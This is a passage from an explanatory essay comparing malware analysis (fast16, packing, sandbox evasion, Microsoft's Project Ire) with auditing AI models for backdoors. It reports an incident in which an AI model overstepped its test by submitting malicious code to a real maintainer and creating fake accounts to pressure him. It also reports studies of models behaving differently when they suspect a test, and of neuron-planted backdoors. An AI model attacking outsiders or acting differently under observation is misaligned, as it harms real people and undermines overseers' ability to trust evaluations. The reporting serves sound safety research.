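Knowing the subject even improved the account of the mechanism. In April, Reversemode had described the function as taking a number from the simulation and returning an altered version. By June, it could explain that the function uses the density to calculate a percentage, then lowers a value related to pressure by that percentage. An analyst could have read every instruction correctly and still missed this, because both quantities are just numbers in memory.

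### Who was the target, and what were they supposed to believe?

The code gives good evidence that fast16 was aimed at nuclear weapons simulations, but the evidence that those simulations were Iranian comes mostly from outside the code. Albright points to the timing, the access the attackers must have had and the focus on uranium. He also says academic publications show that both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were in use in Iran at the time. He doesn't rule out North Korea or possibly Syria as the target.

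His organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), had earlier reported that many recent Iranian studies probably broke a ban on computer models of nuclear explosive devices. That makes Iran a more plausible target, but recent studies are weak evidence about 2005. However, US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on fast16. Israeli and German intelligence believed the work had restarted in 2005. Albright thinks a much smaller effort continued without physical tests, which would have made the simulations especially important.

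It is even less clear what the attackers wanted the engineers to believe. In Zero Day's account, the engineers would have seen pressures that were too low. They might have concluded that a good design had failed, and wasted time and resources trying to fix it. But uranium that compresses too easily could also make a poor design look good, and a team that believed such a result might build a bomb that didn't work. Symantec leaves open whether the victims saw a false failure, a false success or results that made no sense. Albright considers it very unlikely that the faulty numbers were ever used in real equipment.

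The order of the rules is one clue. They fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of the simulation software, and one group for an older build comes after a group for a newer one. One possible explanation is that the engineers blamed the new version for their strange results and went back to the old one, so the attackers added rules for it. This would mean that the results looked wrong to the victims, and that someone was telling the attackers which version the engineers were using. The explanation depends on the groups being in chronological order.

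Reversemode has suggested that a video Israel's prime minister presented in 2018 may show the effects of fast16. The video, taken from an Iranian archive, shows a simulated implosion apparently made with LS-DYNA. Reversemode measured the core on screen and calculated that its density rose to about 2.5 times its initial value, reaching around 47 g/cm³. An early weapons programme should not be able to achieve nearly that much compression, and 47 is one of the numbers in fast16's settings. The pressure also seems to fall for a while as the core shrinks, which is roughly what the sabotage would produce.

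The match on 47 is weaker than it looks. Symantec lists 47 among the settings for AUTODYN, but gives 60 for LS-DYNA. Either number sets the slope of the line, not a density at which the simulation would be expected to stop. Reversemode says it isn't qualified to decide whether the video shows sabotage or just the difficulty of modelling uranium.

Symantec also found a third set of changes, aimed at a program it could not identify. It isn't publicly known whether the victims discovered fast16.

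### Stuxnet posed a similar problem

The obvious comparison is with Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zetter argues that the two were contemporaries, because someone registered domains for controlling Stuxnet in November 2005. Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, whereas fast16 may have persuaded engineers that a working design was flawed.

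When Symantec's researchers analyzed Stuxnet in 2010, they could see that it reprogrammed Siemens industrial controllers, but they weren't experts in industrial control and didn't know what machinery the controllers ran. A Dutch expert, one of the outside specialists who helped them, explained that the devices these controllers run carry identification numbers. The numbers in Stuxnet's code belonged to frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, and this suggested that the target was centrifuges. As with 19.0, the important numbers were already in the code, but the researchers needed someone who knew what they referred to.

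### A language model with the same fault

An engineering firm might use a language model to estimate pressures, and an auditor might find that its answers are up to 10% too low for very dense materials. An unusually successful auditor might also name the neurons responsible, state the density at which the error begins and plot the error curve. The auditor would then know about as much as Reversemode knew about fast16 in April, and would also know the units.

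The auditor still wouldn't know whether anyone had planted the error. It might come from a badly converted table in the training data, just as the Claude model that answered English questions in Russian had learned to do so from faulty translations. Even if the error were deliberate, the auditor couldn't tell from the neurons whether somebody wanted to ruin a weapons programme or a competitor's turbine. A specialist might know who works at those densities and how a 10% error would affect their work.

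In practice, the auditor would probably have less evidence than the people who studied fast16. The number 19.0 was stored in the settings, where anyone could read it. Training can spread a threshold like that across many weights instead of storing it as a single number, so the auditor might have to find the curve by asking the model for the pressure at hundreds of densities. That takes little effort, but only if the auditor already suspects that density matters.

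Comparing answers with an independent source would be a more direct check, and SentinelOne thought it would have defeated fast16. The source has to be independent because another copy of the same model would repeat the error, and a different fine-tune of the same base model might too, just as a nearby infected computer would have given the engineers the same wrong result.

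## Packed malware and malware that detects the analyst's sandbox

SentinelOne's researchers found fast16 partly because every compiled Lua script begins with the same four bytes. Many malware authors try to avoid leaving patterns that are so easy to search for. They vary how their code looks, compress or encrypt it, or write it to do nothing while an analyst is watching. Defenders have found ways around each of these disguises, often because the disguise itself looks unusual.

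### Searching for bytes

The simplest signature is a short run of bytes. An analyst studies a known piece of malware, picks a sequence that harmless programs are unlikely to contain, and adds it to a scanner's database. The scanner looks for that sequence in every file. This is fast, and a match identifies the malware.

An exact sequence breaks easily, as Everett, Raff and Holt (2026), in *Hamm-Grams*, show with three machine instructions that take up five bytes. In the usual notation, with two characters per byte, they are:

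55 29 D2 89 E5

The middle instruction, 29 D2, subtracts a number from itself, which always gives zero. Another instruction, 31 D2, also gives zero, and if the compiler uses it, the file contains 55 31 D2 89 E5 instead. The program does the same thing, but a scanner looking for the first sequence will miss it. This can happen when someone recompiles a program without trying to hide anything.

The wildcard pattern 55 ? D2 89 E5, in which the question mark stands for any byte, matches both versions. It also matches 254 other sequences, so it is more likely to match a harmless file by accident. These five bytes would make a poor signature even without the wildcard, because they are close to the standard opening of a function. A useful signature has to match the malware after small changes but be unusual enough not to match other programs.

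Experts have traditionally written such patterns by hand, which is slow. Everett and colleagues automated the process. Their algorithm groups similar sequences from a large collection of files, puts wildcards where the sequences differ and keeps the patterns that match most often. A simple statistical classifier then learns which patterns indicate malware.

They first tried this on 4,661 malicious Android apps from 20 families. With only 500 patterns of eight bytes each, exact sequences sorted the apps into families barely better than guessing, while patterns with wildcards were more than 80% accurate. With 5,000 patterns, both methods passed 95%. Wildcards helped most when there were few patterns because the exact sequences included many near-duplicates. For example, many were "SHA1-Digest:" followed by different characters, which a single wildcard pattern could cover.

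The test on Windows programs was harder. The classifier learned from 600,000 files and then had to separate harmful from harmless in another 200,000. Everett and colleagues scored it only at false positive rates below 0.1%. This strict limit makes sense, because even at 0.1% a company that scans a million harmless files will get 1,000 false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eight-byte patterns scored 0.684 without wildcards and 0.746 with them. That is a real improvement, but it leaves plenty of malware undetected.

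### Code that looks different in every copy

Wildcards allow for a few changed bytes, but some malware changes nearly all of them. *Polymorphic* malware encrypts its main code with a new key each time it makes a copy. *Metamorphic* malware replaces its own instructions with others that do the same job. Defenders could no longer assume that one threat meant one file, or even a few similar ones. *SandPrint*, a paper on how malware can recognise sandboxes, cites Symantec's count of 65 million new malicious Windows files in 2014 and attributes the rise in such files partly to polymorphism.

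Scanners could still look for the routine that decrypts polymorphic malware's main code, because that routine has to be left unencrypted for the processor to run it. Malware authors then began varying the routine as well.

Researchers also tried to detect what code does, regardless of how it is written. Their detectors used templates such as "a loop that decrypts a block of memory, followed by a jump into that block". *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) investigated how well such detectors would work against an attacker who knew about them.

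Programs are full of fixed numbers, such as the address of the next instruction to run. Moser and colleagues replaced these numbers with calculations that always produce the right number but are hard to work out without running them. One version has 32 steps, and at each step a random number determines which of two paths the program takes. All the paths lead to the same answer, but there are 2³² (more than four billion) of them, so a static analysis tool can't check them one by one. It has to approximate, and then it can't determine the original number. A stronger version includes a type of logic puzzle with no known efficient general solution.

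The team's tool made these changes to finished binaries, so an attacker wouldn't need the source code. It hid where a program jumped, where it kept its data and which system functions it called. The analyst with the suspicious invoice viewer would have lost most of the clues that led her to the encryption code. The altered programs still ran on Windows and Linux, and the method defeated both ordinary scanners and more advanced detectors.

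This was a demonstration by researchers, not a measurement of what malware authors were doing at the time. The disguise also relied on the defender never running the program, because the processor has to work out the real number to use it, and anyone watching can then read it. Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis needs dynamic analysis alongside it, not that static analysis is useless. Their disguise is also conspicuous. No ordinary compiler takes 32 steps and a random number to produce a constant, so a program that does this hundreds of times is worth a closer look.

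### Packing and how to undo it

*Packing* hides a whole program. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory when someone runs it. A disassembler then shows only the routine and a large block of meaningless data. This hides nearly everything Votipka's participants used for their overview, including the readable text and most of the API calls.

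The block of data is a clue, however. Analysts measure how random a file looks by calculating its *entropy*:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the file's bytes with a particular value, and the sum covers all 256 possible values. A file that repeats one byte scores 0. A file split evenly between two byte values scores 1, and a file that uses all 256 equally scores 8, the maximum. Machine code usually scores around 5 or 6, because some instructions are much more common than others. Compression removes that repetition and encryption disguises it, so a packed file often scores above 7.

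A packed program may also have a suspiciously short list of imports, because the routine that unpacks it needs only a few system functions and can look up the rest later. If a file is labeled as a large accounting program but imports only four functions, the analyst has good reason to think that most of the program is hidden.

None of this proves that a file is malicious. Legitimate developers pack programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, and a program containing many photographs may also have high entropy. These clues are useful for triage because the analyst can infer from them that reading the file as it stands would waste time.

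The usual solution is to let the program unpack itself. Antivirus products can do this in an *emulator*, software that imitates a processor and enough of the operating system for the program to start. The emulator runs the program until it writes new code into memory and jumps to that code. The scanner can then search the new code for ordinary byte signatures.

It isn't always obvious when a program has finished unpacking. *Eureka*, a research system for analysing packed malware, runs the program and periodically checks its memory. It uses the statistics of short byte sequences to determine whether the contents have settled into what looks like unpacked code. Once they have, it saves a copy of the memory and passes it to IDA. Packers have responded by using several layers, revealing only part of the code at a time and checking for emulators, so the saved copy may be incomplete.

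Machine learning researchers have mostly left unpacking to others. Kohli and colleagues reviewed 246 papers that apply AI to binaries and found none whose main task was undoing code protection, compared with 41 on detecting malware and 37 on sorting it into families. An AI system can't learn much from a packed program's code until someone unpacks it, and older tools apparently still do most of the unpacking.

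### How long to watch a suspicious program

Running each file in a sandbox gets round both packing and rewritten code, because the program can't do anything without revealing its behaviour. But it takes time. *SandPrint* quotes an estimate by PandaLabs, a security company's research arm, of more than 200,000 new and potentially malicious programs a day. Running each for two minutes would take about 280 machines working around the clock, and running each for ten minutes would take nearly 1,400.

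In 2021, researchers tested how much more a longer run reveals. They ran 100,000 malware samples in an emulator that recorded each run in detail, and tracked the number of requests to the operating system and of *basic blocks* executed (stretches of code with no jumps in or out). Most samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten. The number of requests kept rising steadily, but mostly because the programs were repeating the same code. In the first two minutes, the programs executed 98% of the blocks they would execute during the whole experiment. Another team studied more than 110,000 samples and found that over 90% of the useful information appeared within three minutes.

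These results are a good guide to when a sandbox should stop waiting, but the 98% is a share of the code that ran, not of all the code in the file. If a program quits after five seconds because of a date check, it has executed 100% of the blocks it will execute in that run, but the sandbox has seen none of its malicious behavior. Some of the short runs may have ended this way, while others may have ended because the program crashed or could not reach its operators' server.

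### Malware that keeps quiet

Sandboxes tend to differ from the computers people use. They are often virtual machines, and they may have started recently and contain no personal files. *SandPrint* describes a classifier that could reliably tell sandboxes from real systems, and similar techniques that recognised commercial security products from three vendors. Malware that makes the same distinction can appear harmless until it runs on a victim's computer.

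McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* describes how defenders responded to some of these checks. One type of malware waited until a computer had been on for 20 minutes. Sandbox makers easily solved this by starting each test from a saved copy of a machine that had already been running longer. Another type wasted time by making huge numbers of pointless system calls. This overwhelmed some early sandboxes, but improved ones could detect it.

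Sandbox detection hurt defenders mainly by making a quiet result hard to trust. A file that did nothing in the sandbox might be harmless, broken or malicious but dormant. However, the checks for a sandbox are themselves visible. A calculator program has no obvious reason to check whether it is running on a virtual machine, and quitting as soon as it finds out is even stranger. Developers have worked on detecting this behavior with CAPEv2, an open-source sandbox. They assembled 82 samples covering 30 evasion techniques, wrote 40 signatures for such techniques and added a check for programs that quit after looking for a sandbox.

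Defenders also add documents, pictures and browsing history to a sandbox so that it looks like a computer someone uses. Another method is to run the same file on two different kinds of machine and compare the results. If the file contacts a server on one and quits on the other, the difference is worth investigating even if neither run did any damage. As with packing, the reason can be innocent, since some games refuse to run on virtual machines because players use them to cheat.

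### Weights are already unpacked

Packing can't hide a model's weights the way it hides a program's code. Someone can compress or encrypt the weight file, but software has to restore the numbers before the network can use them. An auditor can then save a copy from memory, and no second set of weights will be unpacked later. The software that restores the weights is an ordinary program, so ordinary reverse engineering works on it.

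An attacker has little need to pack weights, because they are already hard to read. High entropy and a missing import list, which can expose packed malware, are also much less useful as clues for models, because ordinary trained weights look fairly random and have no import list. A byte signature could identify an exact copy of a known bad model, but a little further training might alter numbers throughout the file. Attackers who know how an auditor reads weights may be able to train a model to mislead that method, but this would change the weights themselves rather than wrap them in something else.

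A model may, however, behave differently when it recognises a test. It reads everything in its prompt to do the task, and the prompt might look like a test, so the model wouldn't need a special routine to look for signs of a sandbox.

### Replaying an attack on a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran into a strange version of this problem in July 2026. It was testing how well models with internet access could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*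 (2026), the model took actions beyond what the test allowed in nine of its 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", as if AISI had invented this person for the exercise. Evasive malware acts harmless when it detects a simulation, whereas Mythos 5 attacked after mistaking a real person for part of a simulation.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the scope of the test and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns,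 with another AI system simulating realistic responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

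This is the same kind of experiment as renaming the sandbox machine FIN-01. The researchers changed what the model had been told and watched whether its behaviour changed. The behaviour mostly stayed the same, so a sincere mistake about the maintainer doesn't explain it well. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. For instance, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers use Claude and have such a file.

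### Newer models attacked less and suspected a test more

The team then wrote 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and ran eight models on them, between 200 and 500 times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it stopped short.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
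|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it predicted that it would fail, so a more capable model with the same disposition might be more dangerous. The percentage for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because its long reasoning hit the length limit in 153 of 200 runs.

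The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected far more often that the task was an *alignment* test, meaning a test of whether the model would stay within its limits. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time. Both rates were much higher for the newer models.

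One explanation is that the newer models are better behaved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. The other is that they are better at spotting tests and behave well when they do. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because both traits changed from one model to the next. The transcripts of the replayed incident gave them some reason to take the second explanation seriously, because models generally didn't attack when they suspected an alignment test. But a model can suspect a test and still refuse because the attack is wrong, and the newer Claude models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason.

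None of this shows that the models were hiding anything. Analysts have to find malware's sandbox check in its code, but these models' reasoning, which the researchers could read, included suspicions that they were being tested. Researchers can treat those suspicions as a warning that a good result may not apply outside the test.

That warning is unreliable, though. The gap between 2% and 45% suggests that Mythos 5 could often work out the task's purpose without mentioning it. Some of the gap may come from the question itself, since asking what a task is for hints that it has a hidden purpose. In an earlier UK AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both could tell tests from real use when prompted. In another set of tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research,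 but UK AISI said it could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew they were being watched.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, but the model still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A model may look worse in a test than in real use if it attacks because it infers that nothing is real, or better if it holds back because it infers that someone is checking its conduct. The auditor therefore needs to know what kind of test the model infers it is in.

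A model's claim that its surroundings are fake doesn't excuse what it does there, because the claim can be wrong. Mythos 5 made that claim about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the test isn't real.

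Malware analysts counter sandbox detection by changing the sandbox until the malware can't distinguish it from an ordinary machine. Model testers can similarly make their scenarios more realistic, and AISI is working on this. An auditor with the weights can also look for activations that represent "this is a test", suppress them and run the scenario again. If a model that had refused 300 times then began to attack, the auditor would have strong evidence that its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. If it still refused, the auditor would have to check that the suppression had worked.

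## Project Ire: an AI agent that classifies the files other tools could not

Most of the files an antivirus company sees are harmless, and much of the malware is already familiar, so it needs quick ways to classify ordinary files before anyone opens a disassembler. Microsoft's Defender products scan more than a billion devices, and experts still have to review some of the files by hand. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, introduced an AI agent that reverse engineers these remaining files on its own and decides whether they are malicious.

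### What happens before an expert sees a file

The check that needs the least computation uses a list of known files. Software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and looks it up in the list. A match identifies an exact copy almost instantly, but changing a single byte produces a different hash. *Stairwell launches Backstory to trace malware variants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Stairwell analysed 1,085 public threat reports and found that each malware hash in them led to 2.4 further malicious variants on average. Stairwell was launching a product that finds such variants, so it had an incentive to report a high number. Lists also help with harmless files. Microsoft checks the reputation of programs that people download and warns them about ones it doesn't know.

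Signatures can recognise a whole family of files, but only if somebody has written the right ones. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested a set of handwritten rules on 598 Linux programs. The rules flagged 40 of the 300 harmless programs and none of the 298 malicious ones, partly because the set contained no signatures written for Linux.

Learned classifiers need labelled examples instead of handwritten rules. Choi trained one on five facts about each file: the type of processor it was built for, its size, its entropy, whether it was packed and whether it had a digital signature. The average of its accuracy on malicious files and its accuracy on harmless files was 93.6% for Windows programs and 88.8% for Linux programs. Six language models that were also given each program's strings and imports averaged 92.4% on Windows and 90.9% on Linux.

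The simple classifier benefited from a strong link between processor type and malware in this collection. Among the Windows programs, 88% of those built for older 32-bit processors were malicious, compared with 14% of those built for 64-bit ones. The difference may be smaller among files encountered in practice. Labels can also be wrong. Kohli and colleagues cite a finding that about 40% of the labels in one widely used collection of malware families were unreliable.

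Sandboxes come next because they take minutes per file, and analysts last because they can take hours or days. Microsoft says its analysts suffer from fatigue and that it has no easy way to compare how different people judge similar files.

### How Ire examines a file

Ire receives only the file, with no information about where it came from. Ordinary tools first identify the file type, its structure and any parts that look interesting. Two analysis frameworks, angr and Ghidra, then reconstruct the *control-flow graph*, a map of which pieces of code can run after which. A language model uses the map to go through the program function by function and summarises what each important function does. It can use several decompilers, sandboxes and a documentation search.

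Each result goes into what Microsoft calls a chain of evidence, a log that lets a reviewer trace how Ire reached its conclusion. Ire can also run a validator, which checks the claims in Ire's report against the log and draws on statements written by Microsoft's reverse engineers. Ire then gives a verdict. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reports that the agent applies Microsoft's public criteria, which separate malware from potentially unwanted applications, tampering software and harmless files.

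One report that Microsoft published covers a program that disables antivirus software. Ire found a function that recorded the names of running security products, such as avp.exe, and another that shut down any process whose name contained a given piece of text. Together, these functions are good evidence of the program's purpose. Ire also classified a third function as obstructing debuggers, which the validator flagged as unsupported. The verdict was still right because it didn't depend on the third function. Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules. Kohli and colleagues warn that an AI system inherits such mistakes from the tools that prepare its input.

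If the decompiler misreads a function and the misreading goes into the log, the validator may accept a false claim because it agrees with the log. The experts' statements provide some independent knowledge, but Microsoft acknowledges that no calculation or equivalent check can prove a malware classification right.

### Does the evidence explain the verdict?

A log of evidence also doesn't prove that the evidence is what led the model to its verdict. Choi compared two designs that deal with this differently. In one, a language model reads the evidence and gives a verdict directly. In the other, the model only lists claims about the program, and a fixed formula adds them up:

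score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

For example, suspicious system calls have a weight of 2.2 and network addresses a weight of 1.0. If a model reports suspicious calls of medium severity (×1) and a network address of low severity (×0.75), the score is 2.95. For GLM-5.2, one of the six models, anything below 3.025 counted as harmless, so this program would pass. If the model also found signs that the program starts automatically (2.0 × 1), the score would rise to 4.95 and the program would count as suspicious, but not as malicious, which requires a score of 6.05.

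With this design, an analyst can see which claim decided the verdict. The company can also change the weights and rescore old files without running the model again. Choi did this even for two models that their provider had withdrawn. But direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for transparency, although a better formula might reduce the loss.

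Ire is closer to the direct design, since the language model evaluates the evidence itself. A reviewer can still use its log to check whether the recorded functions justify the verdict, however the model reached it. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that Ire's verdict had several times differed from a human expert's and turned out to be right, but he didn't say how often the expert was right instead.

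### Ire's two tests

Readers need three measures to understand Ire's results. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious. *Recall* is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless files that it flags.

| | Windows drivers | Files other tools couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
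| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The second, much harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for expert review. All were newer than the training data of the language models Ire was using, so that data couldn't have included anything about them.

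In the harder test, nearly nine out of ten of the files Ire flagged were malicious (its precision), but it missed about three-quarters of the malware (its recall was about one-quarter). The two measures are easy to mix up, and Help Net Security wrongly reported that Ire "correctly flagged nearly 9 out of 10 malicious files."

Microsoft didn't say how many of the 4,000 files were malicious, but the other figures imply an answer:

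malicious files ÷ harmless files = [precision ÷ (1 − precision)] × [false positive rate ÷ recall]

This comes to (0.89 ÷ 0.11) × (0.04 ÷ 0.26), or about 1.24, so roughly 55% of the files were malicious. Because Microsoft rounded its figures, the true share could be between 50% and 60%.

So out of 4,000 files, about 2,220 would be malicious and 1,780 harmless. Ire would correctly flag about 580 and wrongly flag about 70. It would leave about 3,350 unflagged, and nearly half of those would be malicious. A flag from Ire was therefore worth acting on, but the absence of one was very weak evidence that a file was harmless. Analysts would still have had to examine more than four-fifths of the files.

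That result is less disappointing given that every other automated tool at Microsoft had already failed to classify these files. Ire was also the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a strong enough case to justify automatically blocking one particular sample from an advanced hacking group.

### Newer results from Ire and other agents

Language models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so a current version of Ire would probably find more malware, but Microsoft hasn't published new rates. Microsoft's web page for the project, *Project Ire*, gives the results for drivers but not for the harder files. According to the page, Ire will become part of Defender under the name Binary Analyzer.

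The main newer result concerns a single file. The security company Acronis had described LOTUSLITE, a program that gives attackers remote control of a Windows computer. Microsoft's researchers searched VirusTotal for files that behaved the same way and found one that wasn't on Acronis's list. On 28 May 2026, only one of 72 security products flagged it. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) reports that Ire classified it as malicious after one run, using only tools based on decompilers. Ire's report covered how the program installed itself, restarted when the user logged on and communicated with its operators. The researchers then compared this report with Acronis's account and concluded that the file belonged to the LOTUSLITE family. A week later, seven of 70 products flagged the file.

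The file contained misleading text. One function was called nf_unRegisterDriver, which sounds as if it works deep inside Windows, but it created the entry that restarted the malware. Ire noted the odd name but did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. Another piece of text read "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda". Mustang Panda is a hacking group that Acronis had tentatively linked to LOTUSLITE. The text might be a joke, a boast or an attempt to frame someone, and Microsoft points out that text like this could also bias a language model's verdict.

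This is a good demonstration of what Ire can do, but it doesn't show how often Ire succeeds, because the researchers chose a file they already had good reason to think was malicious.

A separate benchmark came closer to the problem of auditing a model. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* describes hiding backdoors in programs of about 40 megabytes and asking AI agents to find them with tools such as Ghidra. Most of each program was legitimate, as is most of what a backdoored language model does. The best model when Quesma announced the results, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time but also frequently flagged safe software as dangerous.

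The 2026 survey by Kohli and colleagues still lists agents that plan an entire investigation as a future direction. In their example, an agent suspects that a packed program steals passwords, runs it to expose the hidden code, pauses it at suspicious functions and revises its theory as it goes. They want people to keep making the important decisions, though they also cite a study in which a language model helped novices but did little for experts and sometimes misled them.

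### The same detector on ordinary files

False alarms matter much more when malware is rare. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) illustrates this with a medical example in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. Suppose a test is 99% accurate, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

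The same thing would happen to Ire. Suppose it examined a million files, of which one in 1,000 was malicious, with the same recall and false positive rate as in its harder test:

- It would correctly flag 260 of the 1,000 malicious files.
- It would wrongly flag 39,960 of the 999,000 harmless ones.
- Its precision would be 260 ÷ 40,220, or about 0.65%.

An analyst would have to check about 155 alarms to find one piece of malware. Precision has dropped from 89% to less than 1%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

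This calculation probably understates Ire's precision slightly, because other tools had already failed to classify the harmless files in its harder test, and Ire would presumably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary photo viewer. But even with its results for drivers, its precision on this stream would be only about 4%. For half of its alarms to be real at the recall it achieved on drivers, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless file in 1,200.

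Filters that take little compute solve most of this problem. Suppose that lists, signatures and classifiers correctly label all but 360 of the million files, and that 200 of those 360 are malicious. Ire would flag 52 of the 200 malicious files and about six of the 160 harmless ones, so its precision would return to about 89%. Microsoft would also pay for only 360 detailed investigations instead of a million.

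The drawback is that if a list wrongly marks a file as safe, later stages, including Ire, never examine it and can't correct the mistake. Attackers can exploit this by tampering with software that people already trust, as state-sponsored hackers did with the text editor Notepad++, one of the cases Quesma mentions. A company can guard against this by sending a random sample of approved files through the full analysis.

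### A similar sequence for a model hub

A model hub such as Hugging Face could work in the same order:

1. Compare each weight file's hash with those of official releases and known harmful models. An exact copy of an official release would need no further checks unless the release itself was in doubt.
2. Scan the file for ordinary malicious code, especially if it uses the Pickle format.
3. If the model is a fine-tune, subtract the base model's weights and see whether the changes look unusual for its stated purpose.
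4. Run automatic searches for triggers and a standard set of behavioural tests.
5. Give the remaining suspicious models to an AI agent that can examine the weights and activations.
6. Send the cases that the agent can't settle to human experts.

The early steps would settle fewer cases than they do for programs. Converting a model to another format changes its hash, so the hub would have to recognise common conversions. The hub would also have few confirmed examples of malicious weights to put on a list or use to train a classifier.

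Some attacks might still be easy to catch. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a hidden payload in a capable model, and that leading AI agents can spot the abnormal edits. If an attacker did this to a public model and changed nothing else, the third step would reveal it even sooner, because all the other weights would match the original. The attacker could make the edits harder to find by training the whole model a little further.

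Nobody knows how many publicly shared models contain backdoors. If one in 10,000 did, a detector as accurate as Ire was on drivers would flag 83 of the 100 backdoored models in a collection of a million, but also about 20,000 clean ones. These false alarms would be harder to dismiss than false alarms about programs, because an auditor who fails to find a trigger hasn't proved that there isn't one.

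### What counts as malicious

Antivirus companies can automate verdicts partly because they have written down which behaviors they object to. F-Secure, for example, classifies a file by the actions it can perform, and counts a program that silently encrypts people's files for ransom as harmful. Microsoft's list of potentially unwanted applications includes software that "behaves differently in the presence of security products." An analyst can look for these behaviors in the code.

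Security companies don't always categorise programs the same way. F-Secure puts hacking tools under potentially unwanted applications, while Microsoft labelled the antivirus killer in Ire's test a hacking tool and counted it as malicious. But with written criteria, an analyst can reach a verdict without understanding everything about a program. Because fast16 secretly altered other programs, an analyst could have called it malicious long before anyone recognised the number 19.

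These criteria work badly for models. A language model that can write software can probably write ransomware if somebody gets past its safeguards, so every capable model would count as malicious under a rule about what it *can* do. A rule against behaving differently when security products are present is also hard to apply, because the UK AISI couldn't tell how much the newer Claude models' good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

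A more useful rule might cover what a model does for ordinary users and whether its publisher has told them. If a shopping assistant favours one brand, the hub could accept that as advertising when the model's description discloses it, and remove the model otherwise. The rule would only work if the hub required publishers to state what each model is meant to do. People who plant backdoors would lie, but an auditor who found one could point to a broken rule without having to prove why somebody had put it there.

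## TrojAI: a US programme to detect poisoned models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, dealt with the shortage of confirmed backdoored models by paying researchers to make them. In its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and issued its last test sets in late 2024, testers trained thousands of models, hid backdoors in about half of them and challenged research teams to identify the backdoored ones. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the teams' detectors scored well in most rounds but often failed on models that differed from those the detectors were trained on.

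### Models built for the test

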